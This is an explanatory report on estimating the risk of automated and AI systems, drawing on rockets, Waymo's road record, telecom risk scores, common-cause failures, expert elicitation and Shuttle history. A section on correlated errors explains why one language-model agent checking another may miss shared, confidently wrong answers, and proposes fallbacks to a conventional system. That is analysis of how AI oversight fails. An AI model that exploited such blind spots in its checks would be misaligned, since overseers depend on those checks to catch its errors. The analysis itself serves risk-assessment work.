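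Pooling helps least with the rarest failures. If all six operators had the same failure rate, and none had seen a regional blackout in their 5.3 million changes, the upper bound on that rate would be about one in 1.8 million, which is more than fifty times the figure in the worked example.

### How first-generation systems fared

The US Federal Aviation Administration needs a failure probability for a new rocket to calculate the danger to people below, even if the rocket has never flown. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, its rules start with a reference class, the record of earlier rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances. The 2006 rules required the developer to use the upper end of a 60% confidence interval for the failure rate in that record. If 4 of 10 comparable launches had failed, the developer would have had to use a failure probability of about 58% instead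 of 40%. The current rules no longer prescribe that interval but keep the reference class. Once the rocket has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own results.

The method doesn't require a list of failure modes. An earlier rocket that exploded for a reason nobody had foreseen counts as much as one that exploded because of a known weakness, so the class includes unforeseen failures. An engineer's analysis of a new design is likely to leave these out, so it tends to underestimate the risk of a first flight.

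Choosing the class is the difficult part. A start-up's first rocket could be grouped with all new rockets or only with other start-ups' first attempts, and the resulting estimates may differ widely. The invented operator would similarly have to choose among all automated radio controllers, all those that use machine learning, and its own vendor's first releases. The cases in a narrower class resemble the new system more closely, but there are fewer of them.

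At present the operator could not fill in any of these classes, because network operators seldom publish their software's failures. Failed rocket launches, by contrast, are hard to hide because launches are public. If a regulator asked every operator to report the outages in each new controller's first year, a few dozen answers would be enough for a rough estimate of how often the more common kinds of outage occur.

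### Waymo's record on the road

Unlike the incident databases, Waymo has a count of uses and a legal duty to report failures. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The counts in the table were calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

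| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. With three serious crashes, the 95% range for the expected number over that distance is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human figure.

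The comparison itself is less certain. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, while Waymo's own rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.56. Its advantage therefore depends heavily on choosing the right human figure for the streets where its cars drive, and the company adjusts for this with a statistical model. Police records also miss some human crashes, which probably makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is, and the company corrects for this only in the last row of the table.

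Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but that analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo's total distance is close to the 275 million miles that RAND's method requires to show that a system matches human drivers on deaths. But that figure assumes an unchanged system with no deaths, whereas Waymo's miles come from many software versions and its table combines deaths with serious injuries.

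The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, a gap that became important in November 2026. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company issued two recalls days later (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three cars had driven into construction zones, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

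A good record on city streets could not have set a limit on this risk, because freeways have a different operational profile.

The other recall is harder to explain in that way. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, which officers do at ordinary city junctions. A car that drives on against a signal does not appear in a table of crashes unless it hits something. Similarly, a controller that switched off a cell's backup link would not add to a count of outages until the main link failed.

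## Risk scores and shared failures in telecom networks

Network operators seldom publish how often their software fails, so a regulator that wants to assess their AI needs other information. In 2020 the Dutch Radiocommunications Agency, which supervises the country's telecom networks, hired the research firm Dialogic to study the risks. The resulting report, *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues, 2020), scores fourteen uses of AI by characteristics such as how far a program can act without a person's approval.

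### Scoring a system by its characteristics

The team reviewed research papers and companies' plans, interviewed 15 people and held sessions with experts to check its conclusions. Nine of the interviewees worked for operators, five worked for the equipment makers Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei, and one was a university professor. They knew the networks well, but all except the professor worked for companies that strict rules would affect. The study contains no counts of failures.

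Its model divides risk into probability and effect. Autonomy and predictability determine the probability, while damage and scope determine the effect. Each of these four factors covers two or three characteristics, which the team scored from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). The table shows three of the fourteen uses. The ranges presumably cover different ways of building the same kind of system.

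| Characteristic | Low score | High score | Optical amplification | Self-organising network | Traffic-anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: training | One-off training | Continuous learning | 1 | 6–10 | 10 |
| Autonomy: validation | Thorough tests | No tests | 1 | 1–10 | 10 |
| Autonomy: action | Advises a person | Acts directly | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Predictability: transparency | Engineers can explain it | Black box | 5 | 5–10 | 10 |
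| Predictability: regularity | Linear, same answer every time | Non-linear, partly random | 5 | 5–9 | 10 |
| Predictability: input data | Limited and trusted | Unlimited or untrusted | 4 | 4–9 | 4–10 |
| Damage: possible actions | Few | Many | 2 | 10 | 2–5 |
| Damage: use | Advises a person | Acts directly | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Scope: range | One isolated place | Centre of the network | 5 | 10 | 5–10 |
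| Scope: backup | Two different backups | None | 5–7 | 5–7 | 5–7 |

A learned program can help decide where and when to amplify light signals, which weaken along a fibre-optic cable. In a self-organising network, equipment configures itself, for example when a new base station (the radio equipment that serves one or more cells) identifies nearby stations. The self-organising network scores at least as high as the amplification program on every characteristic except backup, so it comes out riskier however an assessor weights those characteristics. Its ranking against the anomaly detector depends on the weights, because the detector scores worse on most aspects of autonomy and predictability but can take fewer kinds of action.

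The study includes no weights. Van der Vorst and colleagues warn against treating high scores as a reason to ban a use. They did not assess the risk of having people do the same work, or decide how much risk is acceptable. In their view, nobody can build a complete risk model without looking at specific applications and situations. They also accept that their model, like any list of failure modes, leaves out risks nobody could have known about.

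The action and use scores are identical for all fourteen systems because both depend on whether the program acts directly, so adding up the rows would count this trait twice. The backup score is 5–7 for every system, so it cannot help rank them. The validation score covers the whole scale from 1 to 10 for ten of the fourteen systems. This may be the most useful result for an operator, which can lower its own system's score by testing it more.

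The scores are also dated. The team found that people used self-organising functions to set up parts of a network, then turned them off because they were too unstable and adjusted the settings by hand. Less than six years later, T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 automatic antenna adjustments during one storm. The Dutch agency became the Authority for Digital Infrastructure in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes network AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but does not give it a score.

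### The Fine and Kinney score

The Dutch study modelled its approach on a method that the US Navy's laboratories developed in the 1970s for workplace hazards such as deep ditches and unsecured gas cylinders. Fine (1971), in *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards*, introduced the formula, and Kinney and Wiruth (1976), in *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management*, revised its values:

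risk score = probability × exposure × effect

An assessor picks a description for each factor and multiplies the corresponding numbers. In the 1976 version, exposure runs from 0.5 (about once a year) to 10 (continuous), and effect from 1 (minor first aid) to 100 (many deaths). For an exposure of 10 and an effect of 15 (one death, or more than $100,000 of damage), the table shows how the product changes with the probability score. The risk levels are from the Dutch study.

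| Probability | Score | Total | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unimaginable | 0.2 | 30 | Little |
| Highly unlikely | 0.5 | 75 | Moderate |
| Unlikely, but possible in the long term | 1 | 150 | Moderate |
| Unusual, but possible | 3 | 450 | Too high |
| Possible | 6 | 900 | Too high |

If an assessor cannot tell whether a failure is "highly unlikely" or "possible", the total could be anywhere from 75 to 900, and the recommended response could range from simple measures to considering a shutdown. Raising the likelihood score by one step, from 1 to 3, moves the total from the "moderate" level to "too high", and no likelihood score on the scale gives a total in the "high" level between them (160 to 320). The boundaries between levels are also a matter of choice. In the Dutch study, a total of 350 is a reason to consider stopping, but Kinney and Wiruth reserved that advice for totals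 above 400.

A month without failures would hardly help the hypothetical operator choose between these descriptions, because they have no probabilities attached. Fine's original scale does give two probabilities, scoring an even chance as 6 and a one in a million chance as 0.1. The first probability is 500,000 times the second, but its score is only 60 times as high.

Fine's exposure scale is also coarse, since anything that happens many times a day scores 10. Suppose each configuration change has a one in a million chance of blacking out a town. An operator making 10 changes a day would have a blackout about once in 270 years. The invented operator, with 10,000 changes a day, would have 3.65 a year, and one making 700,000 changes a day would have one about every day and a half. All three would get the same score.

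The assessor could avoid this by rating a day of operation instead of a single change. The invented operator has about a 1% chance of a blackout on any day. If the assessor calls that "remotely possible" (1) and gives daily exposure a 6, probability times exposure is 6. When the assessor rated each change, the product was 0.1 × 10, or 1. The same controller gets six times the score because the assessor defined the event differently.

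### Criticism and defence of risk scores

In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) describes 24 problems with scores of this kind. The most basic is that many scales only rank things. A 6 is higher than a 3 but need not be twice as much, so multiplying such numbers has no defined meaning. As a result, a smaller risk can score higher than a larger one. In an example Krisper takes from earlier critics, one leak loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another loses 10 pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the second leak as riskier, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

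Fine and Kinney scores can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose the conditions for one fault arise weekly and those for another arise monthly, and each time there is the same small chance of damage. The damage would cost $900,000 for the weekly fault and $1.1 million for the monthly one, so the weekly fault costs about three and a half times as much per year on average. However, the effect score jumps from 15 to 40 at $1 million. With exposure scores of 3 for weekly and 2 for monthly, and a probability score of 1 for both, the weekly fault gets 3 × 15 = 45 and the monthly one gets 2 × 40 = 80.

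Kinney and Wiruth allow assessors to choose values between the steps, which solves the problem in this case. Their formula for the effect score is the damage in dollars divided by 100, raised to the power 0.4. The two effect scores become 38 and 41, and the totals become about 115 and 83, which puts the risks in the right order. A hundredfold increase in damage raises the effect score only about sixfold. If the probability and exposure scores followed the same power, multiplying the three scores would rank risks correctly but understate the differences between them. The exposure score roughly does, but nobody can check the probability score because the 1976 descriptions have no numbers. Krisper's objection therefore applies more strongly to the Dutch study's 1-to-10 scores, which have no underlying unit.

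The main defence of such scores is that they are useful for setting priorities. Fine called a single score "meaningless" and ranked 26 hazards against one another, then used his own judgment to decide which were urgent. An assessor who is consistently too strict or too lenient will still put most hazards in a sensible order.

Two versions of one example support this defence, but they also show how much scores can vary. Fine scored the danger of a truck sliding off a road into a propane tank at 12.5. Kinney and Wiruth scored a very similar case at about 30, although their factors multiply to 37.5. They used the same values as Fine for probability and effect, but they rated how often traffic passed the tank, whereas Fine rated how often a truck began to slide. Both reports still concluded that moving the tank would cost too much for the benefit and that a cheap barrier was a better idea.

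A recent defence of risk scores comes from proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, used expert scores for 44 ways a treatment can go wrong, first without checks on each patient's plan and then with each of three kinds of check. Using the machine's log files reduced the total score by 40.3%, measuring the radiation by 34.7%, and recalculating the dose independently by 8.5%. The team lists arithmetic on ordinal scales and poor reproducibility among the method's weaknesses, but argues that comparing every option with the same baseline is still transparent and useful, as long as nobody reads the percentages as changes in probability.

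The gap between the first two checks is probably too small to rely on, since it comes from expert opinion. The scores were more useful for identifying which failures each check addresses. The log files worked best for errors in delivering the radiation, and the independent calculation worked best for errors in the dose model, so the team recommends combining the checks. The invented operator could similarly use scores to decide whether to examine its radio controller or its agent first, but not to estimate how many minutes of service its customers will lose.

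### Errors that spread from one system to another

Each Dutch score covers one application, but van der Vorst and colleagues stress that the actual risk depends on how applications interact. In their hypothetical example, a learned program saves power by switching off a base station that has had no users nearby for some time. A second program, which works out where phones can pass from one station to the next, then fails. This makes other stations appear to have less traffic, so the first program switches off more of them.

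Errors can also spread between base stations. If one station wrongly strengthens its signal in some direction, a neighbour may measure the change and make a similar error in its own settings, which the next station may react to in turn. Van der Vorst and colleagues compare such chains to the 2010 "flash crash" on Wall Street, when trading programs responded to one another's sales until share prices collapsed. They add that human traders might have panicked with the same result.

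A simple calculation shows why tests of a single cell can be misleading. If each wrong setting causes *r* more wrong settings on average, and *r* is below 1, one initial error leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

wrong settings. That is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the error can keep spreading until it runs out of cells or someone stops it.

In the worked example at the start, customers lose 365,000 minutes a year to failures of single cells. If *r* were 0.9 and each copied error did as much harm as the first, they would lose 3.65 million, more than they lose to the town-wide blackouts. A test of one isolated cell could then measure the rate of initial errors perfectly and still miss nine-tenths of the harm. Engineers could estimate *r* by putting a wrong setting into a digital twin and counting how many other cells copy it, provided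 the twin reproduces how the controllers respond to one another.

### Backups that fail together

Networks contain many backups. For example, operators often lay cables in rings so that one cut does not isolate a town. But a backup controller identical to the main one does not protect against its errors, because both will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. The Dutch study recommends using a different backup, such as a separately written program or an older version. It gives the example of aircraft navigation systems in which three computers run different versions of the same calculation, and the aircraft uses the result only if all three agree.

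A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for one shared reason. Like the two pumps in the earlier example, two controllers that each fail on one change in 1,000 would fail together only once in a million if their failures were independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures have a shared cause that always affects both. The probability that both fail is

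0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴

or about one in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the shared failures. The table shows other shares, and what happens if the operator adds a third controller that the same cause also affects.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two controllers fail together | At 10,000 changes a day | Three controllers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | Once in 100 days | 1 in 1 billion |
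| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | Once in 9 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | Once a day | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times a day | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third controller reduces the risk a thousandfold if failures are independent, but makes almost no difference if a tenth of them are shared. If failures are shared, an operator would gain more from making the two existing controllers less alike.

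Controllers with no code or defect in common can still fail together if the same conditions, such as storms, make both likely to fail. Suppose 1% of changes are made during storms, and two controllers from different vendors each fail on a tenth of those changes and on no others. Each then fails on one change in 1,000 overall. If their failures within a storm are independent, both fail on one in 100 of the changes made during storms, or one in 10,000 of all changes. This matches the 10% row of the table.

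An operator can measure this dependence for common failures by running both controllers in parallel on the same inputs. In ten days, or 100,000 changes, each controller would fail about 100 times. If the failures were independent, the operator would probably see no joint failures, so ten joint failures would be clear evidence of dependence. For failures too rare to count, analysts have to assume what share would be joint. Fault trees and Bayesian networks can include that assumption but cannot replace it with data.

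### Shared errors in AI models

Recent measurements of shared errors come mainly from language models, and they matter to operators that want one agent to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, in sets of 349 and 71 models. Two related Llama models agreed in 97% of those cases. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed in 99.87%, although the companies have not publicly stated any direct relationship between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so an operator that buys the best model from each of two companies may get less protection than it expects.

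*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models that answered multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because all 15 models failed together on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed together on about one question in 33,000.

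The 87% is how often two systems give the same wrong answer once both have failed. It differs from the share of failures in the table of controllers, which concerns whether two systems fail on the same input. Both figures matter when an operator compares two agents and acts only if they agree. If both agents are wrong on one request in 10,000 and give the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, the comparison misses an error about once in 11,500 requests. It catches the other joint errors because the answers differ.

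Models' confidence may not reveal these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from two providers on 46 difficult questions and found six that all four got wrong. Models from both providers were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is very small and at least one comparison was not statistically significant, so the result is better treated as a reason to test for confident shared errors than as an estimate of how common they are.

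All these results come from exam-style questions, so an operator cannot apply the percentages to radio controllers, most of which are not language models. But the causes may still apply. Two vendors may train their controllers in the same simulator or use the same public software, and two agents may run on the same language model.

*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026), presented at a conference on probabilistic safety assessment, proposes that analysts treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence. A flaw in the training data or the model can affect everything that relies on it, including predictions, hazard detection and the monitoring of operating limits. The paper does not estimate how strong the dependence is, so an operator could not use it to choose a row in the table.

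Valiaveedu also recommends a "guardian angel", a conventional system that takes over from the AI when the risk rises. The invented operator's fixed rule against gaps in coverage is similar. Such a rule is less likely than a second learned controller to repeat the first controller's mistakes, unless the rule and the first controller rely on the same wrong measurement. For example, both might use a report that a neighbouring cell is working when it has lost power.

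## Expert judgement and causal risk models

The hypothetical operator's controller and fixed rule may both fail in a storm, but the operator has no record of how often this happens. Engineers who need such a figure usually ask experts on the equipment. The engineers first break an outage into smaller events, as the 1975 reactor study did, because narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. The quality of the estimate then depends on how the engineers connect the events and whether the experts know the answers.

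### One blackout, two trees and a network

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. For a town to have a blackout of at least two hours, for example, a change has to black out the town and automatic recovery has to fail. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of causes that must all happen together. If any one cause is enough, the engineer multiplies the probabilities that each one doesn't happen and subtracts the result from 1.

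Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one change in a million is harmful and gets past the fixed rule, and that each of these changes blacks out a town. Suppose also that recovery fails if the link to the equipment is down (3%) or the rollback software fails (2%). Recovery therefore fails 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.97 × 0.98), which gives one long blackout in about 20 million changes, or one every five and a half years.

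An event tree works in the opposite direction, from a starting event to its possible outcomes. This one starts with the 3.65 town-wide blackouts a year from the worked example. It uses a rounded figure of 5% for the chance that recovery fails, and an assumed 80% chance that engineers can then restore service through a second link.

| After the blackout begins | Probability | Times per year | Duration | Average customer-minutes lost per year |
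|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery works | 95% | 3.5 | 30 minutes | 2.1 million |
| Recovery fails, engineers use the second link | 4% | 0.15 | 2 hours | 350,000 |
| Recovery fails, a technician visits the site | 1% | 0.04 | 8 hours | 350,000 |

Only 5% of the blackouts are long, but they account for a quarter of the lost service.

Both trees treat the blackout and the failed recovery as independent. A Bayesian network can drop that assumption. It is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it influences, and the engineer gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Here, the weather influences both the blackout and the recovery.

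| Weather | Share of changes | Chance that a change blacks out a town | Chance that recovery then fails | Long blackouts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 2 million | 4.5% | 0.08 |
| Storm | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 50% | 0.91 |

Averaged over all changes, one in a million still blacks out a town, and the chance that recovery fails is still about 5%. Yet long blackouts now happen about once a year instead of once every five and a half years, because half of all blackouts begin in storms, when recovery is least likely to work. Working backwards from a long blackout, an engineer who knew nothing about the weather could be 92% sure there had been a storm.

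An engineer could get the same answer by drawing one set of trees for storms and another for ordinary weather, but with a dozen shared causes this would take thousands of trees.

### Filling in the probabilities

Most of these figures do not require expert opinion. Weather services know how common storms are. The operator can feed its fixed rule 100,000 deliberately harmful proposals on test equipment and count how many the rule misses. If the operator rehearses the recovery procedure 60 times without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 5% on the probability of failure. The operator can also use repair logs to find how long technicians take to reach a site.

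The hardest figure to obtain is the 50% chance that recovery fails in a storm. Records of past storms show how often links went down, but not how the new rollback software would have performed, and the operator cannot black out a town in a storm to find out. This figure also affects the result the most. A long blackout happens about once every two years if the figure is 20%, and three times every two years if it is 80%.

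To get such a number from experts, an analyst can use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them. Each expert privately revises their estimate, and the analyst combines the revised estimates.

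A best guess is usually the value that the expert thinks most likely, which can be far from the average. Suppose an engineer thinks that a repair will most likely take 2 hours, but could take anything from 1 to 15. A common formula for turning such answers into an average, the PERT formula, gives the most likely value four times the weight of each end:

(1 + 4 × 2 + 15)/6 = 4 hours

An analyst who used only the best guess would halve the expected harm.

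### The six-step method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* combines these tools into a procedure for AI. In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. The steps are:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possibilities. The team kept nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
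2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Then split the probability of success into the steps an attacker must complete.
3. Set a baseline for each number from records of attacks made without significant help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help with each step.
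5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system with a given benchmark score.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer, draw a value from every distribution, and calculate the yearly damage. Repeat this many times to get a range of results, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

Splitting a scenario into smaller steps has drawbacks. A list of steps leaves out routes that nobody has written down, which an expert judging the whole attack can allow for. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same small step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

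To check whether reviewers read the baselines critically, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the team tested only one person, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest mistakes. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model may bias their judgement towards its figures.

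Experts link test results to risk by answering questions such as "If this is the hardest task that an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a given group to complete this step with its help?" They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analyst interpolates between their answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier tried this approach on a single step of an attack. The invented operator could similarly ask its engineers how likely the controller is to black out a town in a real storm if it handles every simulated storm up to a given wind speed.

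In the simulation, each draw takes all its values from one expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 1% chance of success and another gives each 10%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and one in 1,000, which average about one in 2,000. If the analyst averaged their answers for each step before multiplying, the result would be about one in 6,000.

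### What the method found for cyberattacks

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Even that required about 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench, with 40 competition problems, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws.

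In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated yearly damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with an AI system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Amateur email fraud had the largest increase at the October 2025 level. In some scenarios AI mainly raised the number of attacks, and in others it mainly raised the damage or the chance of success.

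The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the apparent fall in risk is a product of the method. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. In the repair example, replacing the range of 1 to 15 hours with 1 to 3 would cut the average from 4 hours to 2, although the most likely time is still 2 hours.

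For the ransomware scenario, the team could compare simulated experts with real ones. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would add less risk than a weaker one.

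The human estimates were very uncertain as well. The average increase was higher than at least three quarters of the results, so a minority of very high values largely determined it. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

Language models can fill in thousands of estimates cheaply. Agreement between their probabilities and people's is a reason to keep testing them, but it does not show that either group is right. Jackson and colleagues report a further concern from their workshop, that a language model estimating the risk of language models is assessing a category that includes itself. For now, an operator could use simulated experts to find questions that its engineers have overlooked, and leave the answers to the engineers.

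Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and nobody knows whether the figures are too high or too low overall. They could be too high because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond. They could be too low because the nine scenarios leave out entirely new kinds of attack, and because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, not the rare disasters that can account for most of it.

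### Thresholds, bands and continual updating

An operator may care less about the expected number of blackouts than about whether it exceeds a limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that the risk crosses a threshold. Crossing the threshold could trigger an audit or delay a release. The network covers the conditions that together determine the risk, including defences, whereas the six-step method follows one attack sequence at a time.

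Suppose the invented operator will accept at most one long blackout a year. If recovery has a 50% chance of failing in a storm, the expected number is 0.99, just inside the limit, and an operator that looked only at this estimate would approve the controller. But if the experts consider every failure probability from 20% to 80% equally likely, there is a 49% chance that the true figure is above the limit.

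Such networks become hard to fill in as they grow. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent the Dutch study's example of two programs that keep reinforcing each other's errors.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that a precise probability for an unprecedented event is misleading, and uses broad bands instead. Assessors place each harm on a six-level severity scale and choose a likelihood band, which may span about a factor of ten. They record their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree, they review one another's reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This rule is deliberately cautious, whereas the six-step method gives every expert equal weight.

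The method covers many hazards in limited depth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this choice as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Their spreadsheet tool was still in its first user tests when they published the paper.

Multiplying probability bands makes the result less informative. Suppose engineers put the chance that a storm change blacks out a town between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and the chance that recovery then fails between 10% and 100%. With 36,500 storm changes a year, long storm blackouts could happen anywhere from once in 27 years to nearly four times a year, a range spanning a factor of 100. If the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in each band on a logarithmic scale, and the two errors are unrelated, the middle 90% of results spans a factor of about 23. But if the engineers were too optimistic about both chances, the true figure could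 easily be near the top of the full range.

All three approaches produce an estimate that somebody must revise as conditions change. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, proposed a system that would revise the estimate continually. It would predict how a deployed AI system should behave, compare the prediction with what happens, and use the differences to update its estimates of the risk from the AI system's data, hardware and model. The proposal includes an illustrative example and mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, but no experimental tests. An operator would still have to decide how much harm each kind of behaviour causes.

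### Whether experts know the numbers

Experts are well calibrated if the truth falls within their 90% ranges nine times out of ten. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used elicitation method that tests experts on questions from their own field that the analyst can already answer. When he and Abigail Colson reviewed 33 studies of this kind, more than two-thirds of the 320 experts were so poorly calibrated that chance was unlikely to explain it. Giving more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions generally improved the combined estimates.

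Nobody can yet score the nine cybersecurity experts this way, because the true answers are unknown. As a weaker test, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. Some experts therefore seemed to recognise when their view was unusual, while others hardly did. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

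The operator is in a better position because it can write test questions from its own records. An engineer who cannot give a sensible range for the number of links that failed last winter should have less influence on the estimate for next winter.

Forecasts about AI have often been wrong by wide margins. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score AI would achieve on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

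Experts have also erred in the other direction. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train radiologists.

These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, so they are most relevant to estimates of future attacks. They are less relevant to an engineer's estimate of how often a familiar radio link fails in a storm. Their relevance to estimates of the controller's own behaviour in a storm is somewhere in between.

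### The Space Shuttle's early flights

The Space Shuttle is a rare case of a new technology whose early risk estimates can be compared with a later calculation. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 flights to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones.

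The space shuttle Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The managers' estimate of the risk implied a one in 4,000 chance of any loss by then, while the engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance.

As the shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA analysts used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of losing a shuttle. They estimated that it had been about one in ten per flight early on and had fallen to about one in 90 by the end. By this estimate, the managers' figure was too low for the early flights by a factor of about 10,000, and the engineers' by a factor of ten. The early estimate may be somewhat high, since a one in ten risk per flight would give only an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

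According to the NASA analysts, the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it dropped mainly after the two fatal accidents revealed them. An operator should therefore not assume that its controller becomes safer just because it has run for longer.

A reference class, like the one US regulators use for new rockets, came closer to the Shuttle's actual loss rate than the managers' estimate did. Feynman described a safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. The Shuttle eventually lost two of its 135 flights, or one in 68. If the hypothetical operator could get a similar record for other operators' first controllers, it could require its experts to justify any estimate far below the failure rate in that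 record.

### What rough numbers can decide

The managers' estimate was badly wrong, but it was specific enough for Feynman to challenge. He pointed out that it implied a shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. Had the managers said only that the risk was "very low", he could not have challenged it this way. Supporters of numerical estimates for AI risk likewise value them because analysts can compare them with events and correct them. Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree.

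However, a detailed calculation can hide large omissions. The formula for alternative causes normally includes a "leak", an extra probability for unlisted causes, but the six-step method sets it to zero for simplicity. If the operator allowed a 1% leak in its fault tree, the chance that recovery fails would rise from 4.9% to 5.9%, but the operator cannot measure whether 1% is right. The early Shuttle estimates are a reason not to assume that the leak is small.

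The other common omission is dependence between events, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The six-step method partly addresses this by using the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one. But it does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. It also treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent.

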